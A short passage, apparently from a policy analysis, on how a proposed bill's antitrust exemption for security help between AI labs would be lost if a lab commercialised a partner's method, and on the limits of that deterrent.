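The bill would give labs another reason not to exploit their partners. A lab that receives help would be exempt only if it used the help for security and had reasonable internal controls against other uses. If it put a partner's method into a commercial product, it would lose the exemption for receiving that method. This would deter a lab only where the exchange might otherwise break antitrust law, so it could not replace a deposit or a well-drafted contract.
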